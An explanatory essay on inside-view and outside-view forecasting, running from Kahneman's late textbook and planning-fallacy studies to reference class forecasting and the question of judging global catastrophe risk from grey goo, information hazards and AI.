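# Inside view and outside view: judging whether a new project could cause a global catastrophe

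## The textbook project and the two ways to forecast it

A forecaster can take an inside view or an outside view of how a project will turn out. She takes the inside view when she works from the details of the project, such as its plan, its parts and how they work. She takes the outside view when she sets those details aside and looks up how similar past projects turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s, and people now also use it in budgeting for railways and in arguments about the dangers of new technology.

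For everyday questions, such as when a team will finish a book, psychologists of forecasting generally recommend the outside view, and experiments support this advice. People disagree about whether it also works for judging if a new project could cause a global catastrophe, meaning worldwide harm, up to human extinction. Physicists asked this question about the first nuclear weapons and later about particle colliders, and others have asked it about research on dangerous pathogens and about artificial intelligence. An unprecedented technology has no obvious class of past cases, so it is unclear what a forecaster who wants the outside view should look up. Both sides argue from the same story about a school textbook.

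### Eight years for a textbook

In the 1970s Kahneman convinced officials in Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum on judgment and decision making. The team he assembled to design it and write the textbook consisted of several experienced teachers, some of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development who was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. According to *Beware the ‘inside view’*, an excerpt from Kahneman's 2011 book, the team met every Friday afternoon for about a year. By then they had a detailed outline, had written a couple of chapters and run a few trial lessons, and thought the project was going well. During a discussion of how to estimate uncertain quantities, Kahneman asked everyone to write down, without conferring, how long the team would need to submit a finished draft to the ministry. The team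 already planned to teach this method of collecting private judgments before a group discussion. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

Kahneman then asked Fox whether he could think of other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few, so Kahneman asked how much longer they had needed from the stage this team had reached. Fox said that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Hoping for a reason to expect better, Kahneman asked how the present team compared with the others. Fox said it was slightly below average.

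Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate a few minutes earlier, but that estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. He had not thought to use what he knew about other teams to forecast for his own. After he gave his answer, the team debated for a few minutes and then went on as before. They finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had left both the team and the country, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

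Most of the vocabulary comes from this episode. The two-year estimates were an inside view. The members extrapolated from the number of chapters they had planned and the time the first two had taken, and the more cautious among them probably added a few months. Fox's answer about the other teams was an outside view. Those teams are the reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the new one. The base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome in question, so the base rate of failure here was 40 percent. The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects have gone.

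Kahneman told the story several times, with small differences that matter little to the argument. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, date it to 1976 and leave the expert unnamed. Their raw figures match the later ones: 18 to 30 months from the team, about 40 percent failures, and seven to ten years for the teams that finished. But they describe the resulting forecast as "an even chance of failure", which is higher than 40 percent. They may have rounded the figure, or adjusted it because the expert had ranked the team slightly below the others. Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, told the story to a live audience and added that the team wanted to teach the subject without mathematics.

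The story is weak evidence for the outside view, because it concerns one project and the reference class came from one man's memory in the middle of a meeting. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast "surely a fluke" and says that it should not count as evidence for the method. He instead argues on general grounds that if the forecaster chooses the reference class properly, the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies, and it may show that the inside view is not even close. The forecaster can then adjust for what is special about the case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start from the average for women in the city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the star centre of his high school basketball team.

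### Why the plan misleads

The general grounds are older than the book. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, already used the name "planning fallacy" and distinguished an "internal" from an "external" approach to prediction. They argued that people underestimate how small risks combine. A builder's plan assumes that nothing goes wrong, so the builder finishes on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather or other disturbances. Each disturbance is unlikely, so the builder dismisses them one at a time, but the chance that at least one happens may be large. With ten independent hazards at 10 percent each, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

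The textbook team's hazards included divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, which no one could have listed in advance. A forecaster who takes the outside view doesn't need such a list, because the other teams had their own divorces and illnesses, and the seven to ten years they took already include those delays. According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding a safety margin to the plan is a poor substitute, since the adjusted figure tends to stay too close to the original. They also observed that close acquaintance with a case makes it look unique and hides the relevance of other cases, which explains Fox's silence. Even the wording of the question can have this effect. An expert asked what a new product will cost starts adding up components, but the same expert asked by what percentage the costs will exceed the budget is more likely to remember how far over budget such products usually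 run.

People neglect base rates even when they are given the numbers. The teaching chapter *The outside view* describes an experiment by Freymuth and Ronan (2004), who asked participants to choose a treatment for a fictitious disease. Participants learned how often each treatment worked and read an anecdote about one patient. When a treatment with a 90 percent success rate came with a positive anecdote, 90 percent of participants chose it over an alternative that worked half the time. When the anecdote was negative, only 39 percent did. For a treatment that worked 30 percent of the time, 7 percent of participants chose it after a negative anecdote and 78 percent after a positive one.

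### Students and their deadlines

For a long time, the evidence for the planning fallacy was mostly anecdotal. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found little earlier research on it and ran five studies of their own with university students.

The first involved 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned them and asked when they expected to submit, and when they would submit if everything went as well or as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the real dates. On average, the students' best guess was 33.9 days, and they took 55.5. Only 29.7 percent finished by their best-guess date, and only 48.7 percent finished by their worst-case date. The averages understate the delay because they leave out four students who still had not submitted two semesters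 later.

To test whether students were only stating a hope or showing off, Buehler and colleagues told some of the 104 participants in their second study that the researchers would check their predictions against the outcome. The warning made no difference. Students needed 10.7 days for academic tasks they had expected to take 5.8, and 9.2 days instead of 5.0 for chores such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning a flat. They had been 70 to 74 percent sure of meeting their dates but met about 40 percent of them.

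The third study examined the mechanism. Seventy-eight students spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder while they worked out when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71 percent of those thoughts were plans for the work, 3 percent were problems that might come up, and 7 percent were about past experience, mostly memories of success. When the experimenter asked, most students could describe a time they had finished late, but they attributed their own lateness to passing circumstances more often than they did a friend's.

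That suggests an obvious remedy, which the fourth study tested. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when they finished. A control group simply predicted when they would finish. Before predicting, a second group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then had to connect it to the tutorial by working out what date they would finish if they behaved as usual and writing a plausible story of how that could happen. In a fifth study, another 123 students acted as observers, and each predicted when one member of the control group would finish.

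| Who predicted | Predicted days | Actual days | Average miss in days | Share done by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who connected the past to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers who saw the student's plans | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 66% |
| Observers who saw the student's record | 8.8 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |
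| Observers who saw both | 8.7 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 71% |

Remembering alone had almost no effect. Connecting the memory to the task removed the bias entirely, and writers who recommend the outside view like to cite this result. But the fourth column shows that students who made the connection missed by just as much as the others. Their errors went in both directions, so they averaged out to zero. The observers paid far more attention to the record (48 percent of them mentioned it, against 2 percent of the students), but they were too pessimistic by about as much as the students had been too optimistic.

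The students reported that they usually finished such assignments about a day before the deadline. They finished this one roughly three days early when they had a week, and five days early when they had two weeks. A forecast based on their usual finishing time would therefore have been much too pessimistic, presumably because an hour at a computer is easier to fit in than the assignments they had in mind. Buehler and colleagues concluded that they had no compelling evidence that people can use memories of their own past performance to make their estimates more accurate. The experiments are strong evidence that plans mislead in a predictable direction, but much weaker evidence that using a reference class makes any single forecast more accurate.

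Later work mostly extends the first point. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a Christmas shopping study that the same three researchers reported in 2002. One group had to specify where, when and how they would shop, and they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A control group, which only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Planning in more detail made people's forecasts more optimistic without making them finish earlier, which is evidence against the natural assumption that a more thorough inside view is a better one.

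The effect of thinking about a task depends on what people think about. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) had people plan in reverse, from the finished task back to the present, and those people predicted longer completion times. This is still an inside view, but it seems to make obstacles easier to see. People also don't always neglect the past. In a thesis on time estimates, Thomas found that people who had already done all or much of the same task estimated its duration more accurately, and argued against Kahneman and Tversky that people do take previous experience into account. He also found that the bias varied with the length of the task. Having done the same task before is about as good as a reference class gets, though, and few people planning something large have that advantage.

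### From railways to software

Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor emeritus at Oxford's Saïd Business School, turned the outside view into a budgeting method called reference class forecasting. To estimate the probability of a 10 percent cost overrun, a planner counts how often comparable projects ran over by 10 percent. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, traces the method's first use to a mass transit project in Scotland in 2004 and estimates that hundreds of projects, if not thousands, now use it, including London's Crossrail railway.

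The method needs records of finished projects, and Flyvbjerg had spent years collecting them. *The outside view* puts his typical cost overruns at 44 percent for rail, 33 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. A planner who applied the rail figure directly would budget £1.44 billion for a line estimated at £1 billion. Forecasters also overestimated the demand for rail projects, typically by 51 percent. The two errors multiply when planners divide benefits by costs to decide whether to build, and Flyvbjerg reports in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the resulting ratios are often wrong by several factors.

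These numbers leave no doubt that project forecasts run optimistic, but they don't separate the planning fallacy from salesmanship, since promoters who want approval have a motive to quote a low price. The students had no such motive, which is one reason their late theses are useful evidence. A history of overruns also doesn't establish that the corrected budgets are closer to the final cost. Establishing that requires comparing methods, which Lovallo and others did in 2012 with private equity investments. According to *The outside view*, an outside view did better than reasoning from a few analogies that the investor happened to know. Even if they are no more accurate, unbiased budgets are useful to a government that pays for forty railways, because the errors cancel out across the forty, though someone with a single project doesn't get this benefit.

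None of this works on people who think their project belongs to no class. Kahneman and Lovallo noted in 1993 that decision makers readily "consider problems as unique". The habit has official support in project management, where the Project Management Institute, the profession's largest body, includes the word "unique" in its definition of a project. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) set out to measure the habit's effects. They approached 365 organisations, of which 34 had usable records and agreed to share them, and interviewed the leaders of 219 completed IT projects. Each leader rated from one to ten how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore difficult to compare with others.

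For the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point of perceived uniqueness went with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. The estimated risk of an extreme overrun, 76 percent or more above budget, was 1 percent for projects at the bottom of the scale and 37 percent for those at the top. The researchers then searched a database for precedents for the 59 projects that had scored seven or higher, and found one for each in the same organisation or industry. A manager at a logistics company had described his project as absolutely unique. It was the company's first installation in the Czech Republic of a standard software package that it already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites.

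The finding is narrower than the working paper's abstract suggests. Perceived uniqueness had no significant relation to delays (108 projects) or to shortfalls in benefits (only 38 projects). A more serious problem is that the leaders rated their projects after they had ended, and a manager who has overspent heavily has a motive to remember the project as unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that their statistics cannot rule this out, though they argue from other research that the belief leads to overruns. *The Uniqueness Trap* omits this concession and says that, statistically speaking, uniqueness bias caused the overruns. That claim is too strong for the published data. Managers do call ordinary projects unique, and the projects they call unique cost more than planned, but it is still unclear whether the belief causes the overruns or the overruns cause the belief.

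In one of Flyvbjerg's cases, he made the mistake himself. In 2004 a Swedish official asked him what it would cost to decommission the country's nuclear power plants, which would take decades, and to store the waste for centuries. The government needed a figure so that it could make the industry pay into a fund. No country had yet carried out such a programme, and Flyvbjerg replied that he had no data and could not help. But the official had noticed that his consultants put the cost risk of decommissioning below the risk Flyvbjerg had documented for roads, bridges and railways, which made no sense because people have been building those for generations. The official proposed treating the transport risk as a minimum and adjusting the payments as experience came in, and this became Swedish policy.

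Past cases can therefore help a forecaster even when none of them closely matches the new one. The official got a lower bound, and for that he had to judge that dismantling reactors is riskier than building roads. It also helped that Sweden could correct the payments later. The usefulness of such borrowed figures depends on how alike the projects are, and Flyvbjerg's own recent results are a reason for some caution. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 types of project and rejected the hypothesis that IT is like the rest. IT had the worst cost risk of all, so a software budget based on the record of bridges would have been too low.

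### Where the evidence stops

All of these studies drew on finished cases. Students hand in theses each year, cities open new railways and companies install software, so researchers could compare what happened with what people had predicted. The predictions concerned time, cost, benefits or whether the job would get done at all. Nobody in this literature compared the two views on a kind of disaster that has never occurred and might occur only once.

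The work on uniqueness comes closest, but it doesn't show how to forecast a project that really is unique. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that truly unique projects are almost non-existent. They have challenged hundreds of managers to name one and say that none has produced a convincing example. Even the Apollo programme doesn't qualify, according to NASA's leaders at the time, who insisted that hundreds of earlier spaceflights had already supplied the basic knowledge for a moon landing. But if none of the 59 most "unique" projects in the sample was unique, the sample can't tell us how to forecast one that is. It shows that people claim the exemption far too often, but not that nobody is ever entitled to it.

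Kahneman and Tversky recommended the external approach, but in the same report they wrote that many prediction problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record of past outcomes. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They said that in such problems the expert has to rely exclusively on what is known about the case itself.

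## Why lateness and catastrophe are different questions

Kahneman's team used the inside view to estimate that their textbook would take about two years, and they were badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, discussed the case in *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a post written as a dialogue in which a character called Plato wants to use the outside view for everything and a sceptic named Phaecrinon wants to restrict it. Phaecrinon grants that the outside view gives better answers for problems like writing a textbook, but adds that even with an inside view, the writers would have rightly concluded that "the project was unlikely to destroy the Earth".

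Yudkowsky's remark is plainly true, but the reason is less obvious, and he doesn't develop it. The team had the same information for both questions: an outline, two chapters and a year of Friday meetings. Counting past textbooks would also have given the right answer about whether theirs would cause a global catastrophe, but nobody on the team needed to count them to know that answer.

To predict when the textbook would be finished, the team had to allow for the illnesses, divorces and slow officials that their outline left out. They could ignore these events when judging whether the textbook could cause a global catastrophe, because such events could delay the book but not make it deadly.

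### Two kinds of inside view

The two questions also call for different kinds of thinking. A forecaster who wants a date usually makes a plan-based forecast, imagining the intended steps being carried out and adding up the time they take. A forecaster who wants to know whether a project could destroy the Earth needs a mechanism-based forecast, which means asking which causal paths could lead there, whether or not anyone intends them. Both are inside views because both work from the details of the case. The distinction is this report's explanation of why Yudkowsky's remark is true. No experiment has established it, and neither he nor the psychologists use these terms.

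Most of the faults psychologists have found in the inside view concern plans. Kahneman and Lovallo blame over-optimistic forecasts on an inside view that "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios", and Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, says his team's estimates were closer to a best case than to a realistic one. The students who thought aloud about their assignments talked mostly about plans and hardly at all about possible problems. These results are good evidence against using plans to forecast completion dates. They provide little evidence about how well people look for ways a project could cause harm, and none that people do it well.

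A forecast based on a project's plan can't establish whether the project could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory sets out to build a machine that copies itself. Its plan includes a design stage, a prototype, some tests and a paper, but no stage in which the machine escapes. Unless a project aims at harm, as a weapons programme does, its plan won't include a catastrophe, so the plan for a dangerous project looks as harmless as the plan for a safe one. A director who promises that nothing terrible will happen in the ordinary course of the work is only describing the plan.

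### What a catastrophe needs

For a project to cause a global catastrophe, it generally has to supply four things:

- a source of harm
- a way for the harm to spread or grow
- reach beyond the place where it starts
- a failure by everyone else to stop it

A large enough explosion could skip the second, but most accidents can't. The chance of a catastrophe along one path is therefore a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(source) × P(growth) × P(reach) × P(nobody stops it)

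Each term is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each of the four terms were one in ten, the chance of the whole path would be one in 10,000. Any one of many small hazards can make a project late, but a path like this leads to catastrophe only if all four steps happen.

A forecaster who multiplies the four numbers as if they were unrelated may get a figure that is far too low. For example, a machine that can feed on almost anything outdoors will spread better and will also be harder to stop. The product is also only as good as the guesses that go into it. It is most useful when one of the numbers is close to zero for a reason the forecaster understands.

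A bad chapter on probability in the textbook might teach some teenagers to reason badly, and a popular edition could spread the mistake to other schools. That harm would be far too small to be a global catastrophe, and a teacher could correct it. The forecaster can conclude this without knowing how long the book will take, who will fall ill or whether the ministry will lose interest, so a fourfold error about the date wouldn't change the conclusion.

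### A bridge and a self-replicating machine

A new bridge shows the difference between the two kinds of forecast more clearly, because the same engineers often make both. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Phaecrinon points out that engineers can build a bridge unlike any other and calculate its properties in advance by computer simulation. They can do this because they know precisely how the parts behave. But the simulation doesn't account for strikes or lawsuits, and bridges usually cost more than planned. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice that its members should never rely solely on civil engineering technology to forecast a project. An engineer can correctly calculate the load a bridge will bear and still get its budget wrong. A collapse would kill people on the bridge and beneath it, but the harm wouldn't spread, because one bridge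 falling doesn't make others fall.

Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* took an inside view of a machine that nobody had built. Drexler, an engineer, described assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like blowing pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days", and that a simple laboratory accident could start it. He also argued that such replicators could be too small, tough and fast to stop, at least if nobody had prepared. People came to call this scenario "grey goo".

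Fourteen years later someone did the arithmetic. Robert Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, examined how fast such machines could eat the living world. He was then a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas. Rock holds too little usable energy for them, but plants and animals would supply both fuel and carbon. If a population grows exponentially, the time it needs to convert the biosphere is

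t = τ × ln(M / m)

where τ is the time scale on which the machines replicate, m is the mass of the first machine and M is the mass of machines that the carbon in all living things could supply. Freitas put m at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and M at about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, which makes the logarithm about 76. With a replication time of 100 seconds, the whole process would take 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes per generation.

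That calculation covers only growth and assumes that the machines are already everywhere there is material they can consume. Machines drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single release site, three days from 100 evenly spaced sites, and 40 minutes from a million. On these figures, a laboratory accident with wind-borne replicators would take weeks, and Drexler's "matter of days" would require someone to release them in many places at once. A shortage of materials might also slow the machines, because the designs of the time used so much sulphur, compared with what living things and rocks contain, that copying could take up to 41 times as long.

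Self-replicating machines that consumed the biosphere would give off heat. Freitas estimated that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to finish, while faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to notice. He concluded that in every scenario he had examined, people watching for the replicators could detect them early. He also thought machines able to consume the whole biosphere were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because they would be so hard to design.

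Freitas's paper shows what a mechanism-based forecast can do for something that has never existed. Readers who doubt his conclusion can dispute a specific step, such as the wind speed or the energy needed per kilogram. But nobody has tested his figures on a real machine. Even if the physics allows defenders 20 months, the forecast is reassuring only if someone is monitoring and has a defence ready.

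Drexler later revised his own account. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Its message, as Drexler (2004) summarised it for a general audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, was that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. He still held that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, though nobody could build one with the tools of the day. But he now saw less reason to build one, because if a factory without free-living replicators does the job better, an honest manufacturer never needs to create the source of harm. Drexler had a stake in this, since he complained that fear of grey goo had set back discussion of his field, but his argument is about engineering and other engineers can check it.

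Designers who want replication anyway could block a different step. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, recommends two designs. A "broadcast" machine depends on instructions from outside, and a "vitamin" machine depends on a special material that its surroundings don't supply. The survey claims that either design removes almost any possibility of replication outside a highly artificial setting. These measures guard against accidents, but someone who wanted a weapon would leave them out. *Unbounding the Future*, a book on the website of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, describes accidents as seemingly manageable and deliberate abuse as the far greater problem. A forecast that a careful laboratory's machine can't escape is therefore weak evidence about a hostile laboratory's machine.

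The planning fallacy still matters here, because a replicator can't escape until someone has built it. Whether a working one will exist by a given year is partly a question about schedules, and the record of late and abandoned projects is a reason to expect it later than its builders do. But a ten-year delay wouldn't make the finished machine any safer.

### A book that spreads dangerous knowledge

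One reader objected to Yudkowsky's remark about textbooks and the Earth, commenting that "Eric Drexler might have something to say about that", and so might one or two physicists of the twentieth century. The commenter didn't explain. Perhaps the point was only that some projects could destroy the Earth, which Yudkowsky hadn't denied. Or the commenter may have meant that writing a book is not obviously harmless if the book can teach someone how to cause a catastrophe. Drexler described runaway replicators in a book, and physicists wrote down much of the knowledge that later went into nuclear weapons.

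In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this kind of danger an "information hazard", a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea. Bostrom's example of an idea is using fission to make a bomb, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs to work out the details. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. Even public facts may become more dangerous when an author draws attention to them, because this shortens the search for someone looking through many possible ways to do harm.

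A book of this kind can meet the conditions that Kahneman's textbook failed. The source of harm is the capability it describes, readers copy the text and spread it widely, and nobody can reliably withdraw an idea once it is out. Trying to suppress the book may even help it spread. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But such a book causes harm only if a reader has both the wish and the means to act on it, and for most dangerous knowledge, few readers have both.

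The plans for the two books would look alike. Each book has an outline, some draft chapters and a deadline that its authors will probably miss. The books differ in what a reader could do with their contents, so the forecaster has to consider what people outside the project could do after it ends. Yudkowsky's remark still holds despite the objection, because he said only that a project like Kahneman's was unlikely to destroy the Earth, but it doesn't apply to every manuscript that someone calls a textbook.

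This doesn't mean that authors should keep quiet. Bostrom lists ways knowledge can do harm but doesn't try to estimate how common or serious they are. He thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as if the hazard didn't exist, because the benefits of information may far exceed its harms. He also warns that secrecy policies have often served special interests.

### Paths that nobody listed

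The physicists' experience is also a warning about forecasts based on known mechanisms. As Bostrom tells it, many of them had entered the profession for the joy of discovery, and after Hiroshima and Nagasaki they found themselves complicit in the deaths of perhaps 200,000 people. Some of the groundwork for the bomb was basic research in quantum and particle physics. A physicist doing that research in the 1920s could have looked carefully for ways it might lead to mass death and still missed the bomb, because nobody had yet discovered fission. Bostrom calls the naivety of that time perhaps excusable, but he cites Leo Szilard, who conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, as evidence that much of it was avoidable from then on.

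Overlooking something that could go wrong, such as an illness that delays a project or a path to catastrophe, makes forecasts of both lateness and catastrophe more optimistic. But overlooking an obstacle to catastrophe pushes the estimated risk up. Drexler's 1986 warning left out waste heat and the shortage of sulphur, and it made the replicators look faster than Freitas later found them. A forecast based on mechanisms can therefore exaggerate the danger it describes and still miss a worse one.

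Forecasters can allow for unforeseen delays by checking how long similar projects took, because those times include delays that the other teams didn't foresee. But a forecaster who worries about an unknown path to global catastrophe has no finished cases of that kind to consult.

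## The dispute over when each view should dominate

Kahneman and Tversky told experts to rely on what they know about the case itself when there is little or no record of past cases. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people give up on the outside view too early. He and Yudkowsky argued for years, first on a mailing list and then on blogs, about when a forecaster should trust the record of past cases over an account of how the new thing works. They usually used AI as the example.

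### A mailing list in 2005

In October 2005, Hanson posted *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* to Extropy-Chat, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. He reported Kahneman and Lovallo's claim that the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people apply both methods with equal skill. He asked whether we overestimate technical change because we imagine the process that will produce an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took.

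Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that nothing in the past was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He said an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated flips of the same coin, where the odds stay the same and no flip affects another. The textbook forecast had worked because its reference class was obvious. Kahneman could ask an expert what had happened when other people tried pretty much the same thing, but someone forecasting AI has to make up a reference class first.

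Hanson suggested using as a reference class all the times someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was similar to it, then counting how often the event happened and how long it took. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find in this class when he chose it. He asked why Hanson had not chosen all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. Since there was no list of such cases, whoever compiled one would tend to remember the flops or the triumphs, depending on which he wanted to find. Yudkowsky also declined to define "obvious", because he expected people to argue their way around any definition.

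Hanson was willing to accept some of this and use the outside view anyway. He said an analyst can run statistics on any set of cases, and risks bias by leaving things out because of how they would change the result. He thought inside views fail so often that even a rough comparison with past cases will usually beat them. His example was simple linear models, which add up a few weighted facts about a case and often beat an expert's intuition. He also quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat their problems as unique even when they have useful records. A strict test for reference classes would give those people an excuse to ignore the records.

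Both men thought the inside view was prone to bias, but they disagreed about whether a made-up reference class was any better. A month later, another member of the list wrote that forecasting by scenario suffered from many cognitive biases, and Yudkowsky (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, agreed and added one more.

Requiring past cases to be as interchangeable as coin flips is too strict. Fox's curriculum teams were not interchangeable, since he could rank Kahneman's slightly below average. A Swedish official used the cost risk of roads and railways to estimate that of dismantling reactors, and got a useful minimum even though the projects were hardly alike. But Yudkowsky was right to worry about invented reference classes. Hanson suggested counting the predictions that claimed "nothing else was similar", but whoever does the counting decides which predictions qualify, and Hanson didn't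 do the count.

### Plato and the software manager

By June 2008 the argument had moved to the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky published *The Outside View's Domain*. His character Plato borrows an argument from the real Plato's *Phaedo*. Sleeping and waking are opposites, and each comes from the other. Life and death are also opposites, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must exist in the house of Hades. When Phaecrinon objects that life and death are different from sleeping and waking, Plato accuses him of making excuses, like a software manager who says his project is different because he has better programmers.

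Nobody can answer Plato's charge of special pleading under his own rules, because he treats every difference between cases as an excuse, which makes it impossible to show that a comparison is bad. When Phaecrinon points out that Kahneman compared things almost as alike as flips of one coin, whereas Plato is comparing processes that work in different ways, Plato replies that this is one more difference and therefore one more excuse.

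Still, Plato has a point, because the manager's excuse and Phaecrinon's objection sound the same. The IT managers in Flyvbjerg's study also called their projects unique, and the researchers found a precedent for every one they checked. A forecaster can tell a good objection from an excuse by asking whether the claimed difference affects what causes the outcome. Better programmers still fall ill and wait for the client's decisions, so the record of late projects applies to them. What wakes a sleeping person does not wake a dead one, so the record of sleepers waking does not apply to the dead. But a forecaster who reasons like this is using an inside view to decide whether the outside view applies.

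Phaecrinon then asks how anything can succeed for the first time. The Wright Flyer flew after all earlier flying machines had failed. Very few of the possible arrangements of metal and fuel would land on the Moon, and engineers picked one of those few in advance. Plato answers that we trust the inside view when the outside view gives us reason to, as it does for engineers, who have often shown that their calculations work.

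A forecaster who wants to know whether to trust a calculation has to look up how earlier calculations turned out. This starts a regress, because she must first decide which earlier calculations count. Someone judging the Wright brothers' design could have compared it with all earlier flying machines, or only with those whose designers had taken careful measurements. To choose, she would need to know why the earlier machines failed, which is a question about mechanisms and so requires the inside view. The inside view also depends on past cases. Plato points out that engineers rely on them when they assume each screw will behave as it has on every other occasion. So neither view can settle on its own when to use the other.

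Phaecrinon's own proposal divides problems into three domains.

| Kind of problem | Example | What he recommends | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new whole made of well-understood parts | A bridge unlike any other | The inside view | People routinely predict the results with great precision |
| A task that many people have attempted | A textbook, Christmas shopping | The outside view | Predictions miss, usually because they are too optimistic |
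| A process with a new or poorly understood structure | Life and death, for the ancient Greeks | A cautious inside view, or no forecast | People can't agree on what it resembles |

This division is sensible, but a single dangerous project can raise questions in all three domains. The completion date of a self-replicating machine, for example, belongs in the second row, with textbooks. How much waste heat it would give off belongs in the first, because physicists understand heat. How people would respond to its escape probably belongs in the third. A forecaster would therefore do better to classify each question separately than to assign the whole project to one domain.

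For the third row, Phaecrinon says that one should reach even a tentative conclusion only when the support for it looks extremely lopsided. Plato replies that a poor estimate can still be the best one available. Someone who has only ever seen humans sleep, and has to guess how long a cat will sleep, might as well start from the human figure. Phaecrinon answers that we may learn nothing from a resemblance, and notes that life also resembles a candle, which burns down and doesn't light again the next day.

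He does claim that arguments about internal causes have one advantage, which is that people can test them. Two people who disagree about how a machine works can find the step they disagree on and check it. They couldn't do this if one said that life is like sleep and the other said that it is like a candle.

This is true of some disputes. For example, a reader who doubts Freitas's wind speed can measure the wind. But nobody can measure how a machine behaves before it exists, and Phaecrinon limits the claim to disputes that are "empirical at all". Reference classes are also more testable than he allows. If two forecasters use different classes to predict the cost of railways, we can check their predictions against the costs of the next forty railways. Such a test is impossible only for something that might happen once, such as a global catastrophe.

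Yudkowsky's dialogue ends with Plato saying that two people who argue about causes may only be "coming to agreement on folly", and that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view. The dialogue gives no answer. I doubt a general one exists, since an argument can be wrong because of a step people missed, even when every step they thought of is easy to check.

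### Uncertainty weakens both views

Just before the dialogue appeared, Hanson had published an outside view of the "singularity", a future jump in economic growth that AI might set off, and he took the dialogue as a reply to him. In *Parsing the Parable*, Hanson (2008) said he had never claimed that his outside view was the only one or that it was better than every inside view. He wrote that reasonable people should agree that both views are valuable and "typically of roughly comparable value".

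Hanson's 2008 position was milder than what he had written before. A commenter on *The Outside View's Domain* quoted a 2007 post in which he said that most, perhaps all, ways of overcoming bias amount to letting an outside view overrule an inside view. The 2008 position is easier to defend, and Yudkowsky's Plato doesn't hold it.

Hanson's main argument was that greater uncertainty does not always strengthen the inside view relative to the outside view. He granted that an analyst who compares past cases has to choose which cases to include, which facts about them to record and what kind of model to fit. The less anyone knows, the more people will disagree about these choices, and the less useful the outside view becomes. But an analyst who models the new case itself has to pick a few factors to focus on and guess their values, and people will disagree about those choices too.

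Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability of a catastrophe by multiplying guesses for four steps, and each guess could be three times too high or too low. If all four guesses err in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. With a central estimate of one in 10,000, the true probability could then be anywhere from about one in 120 to one in 810,000. A forecaster who distrusts reference classes because they are vague should be just as worried about that range.

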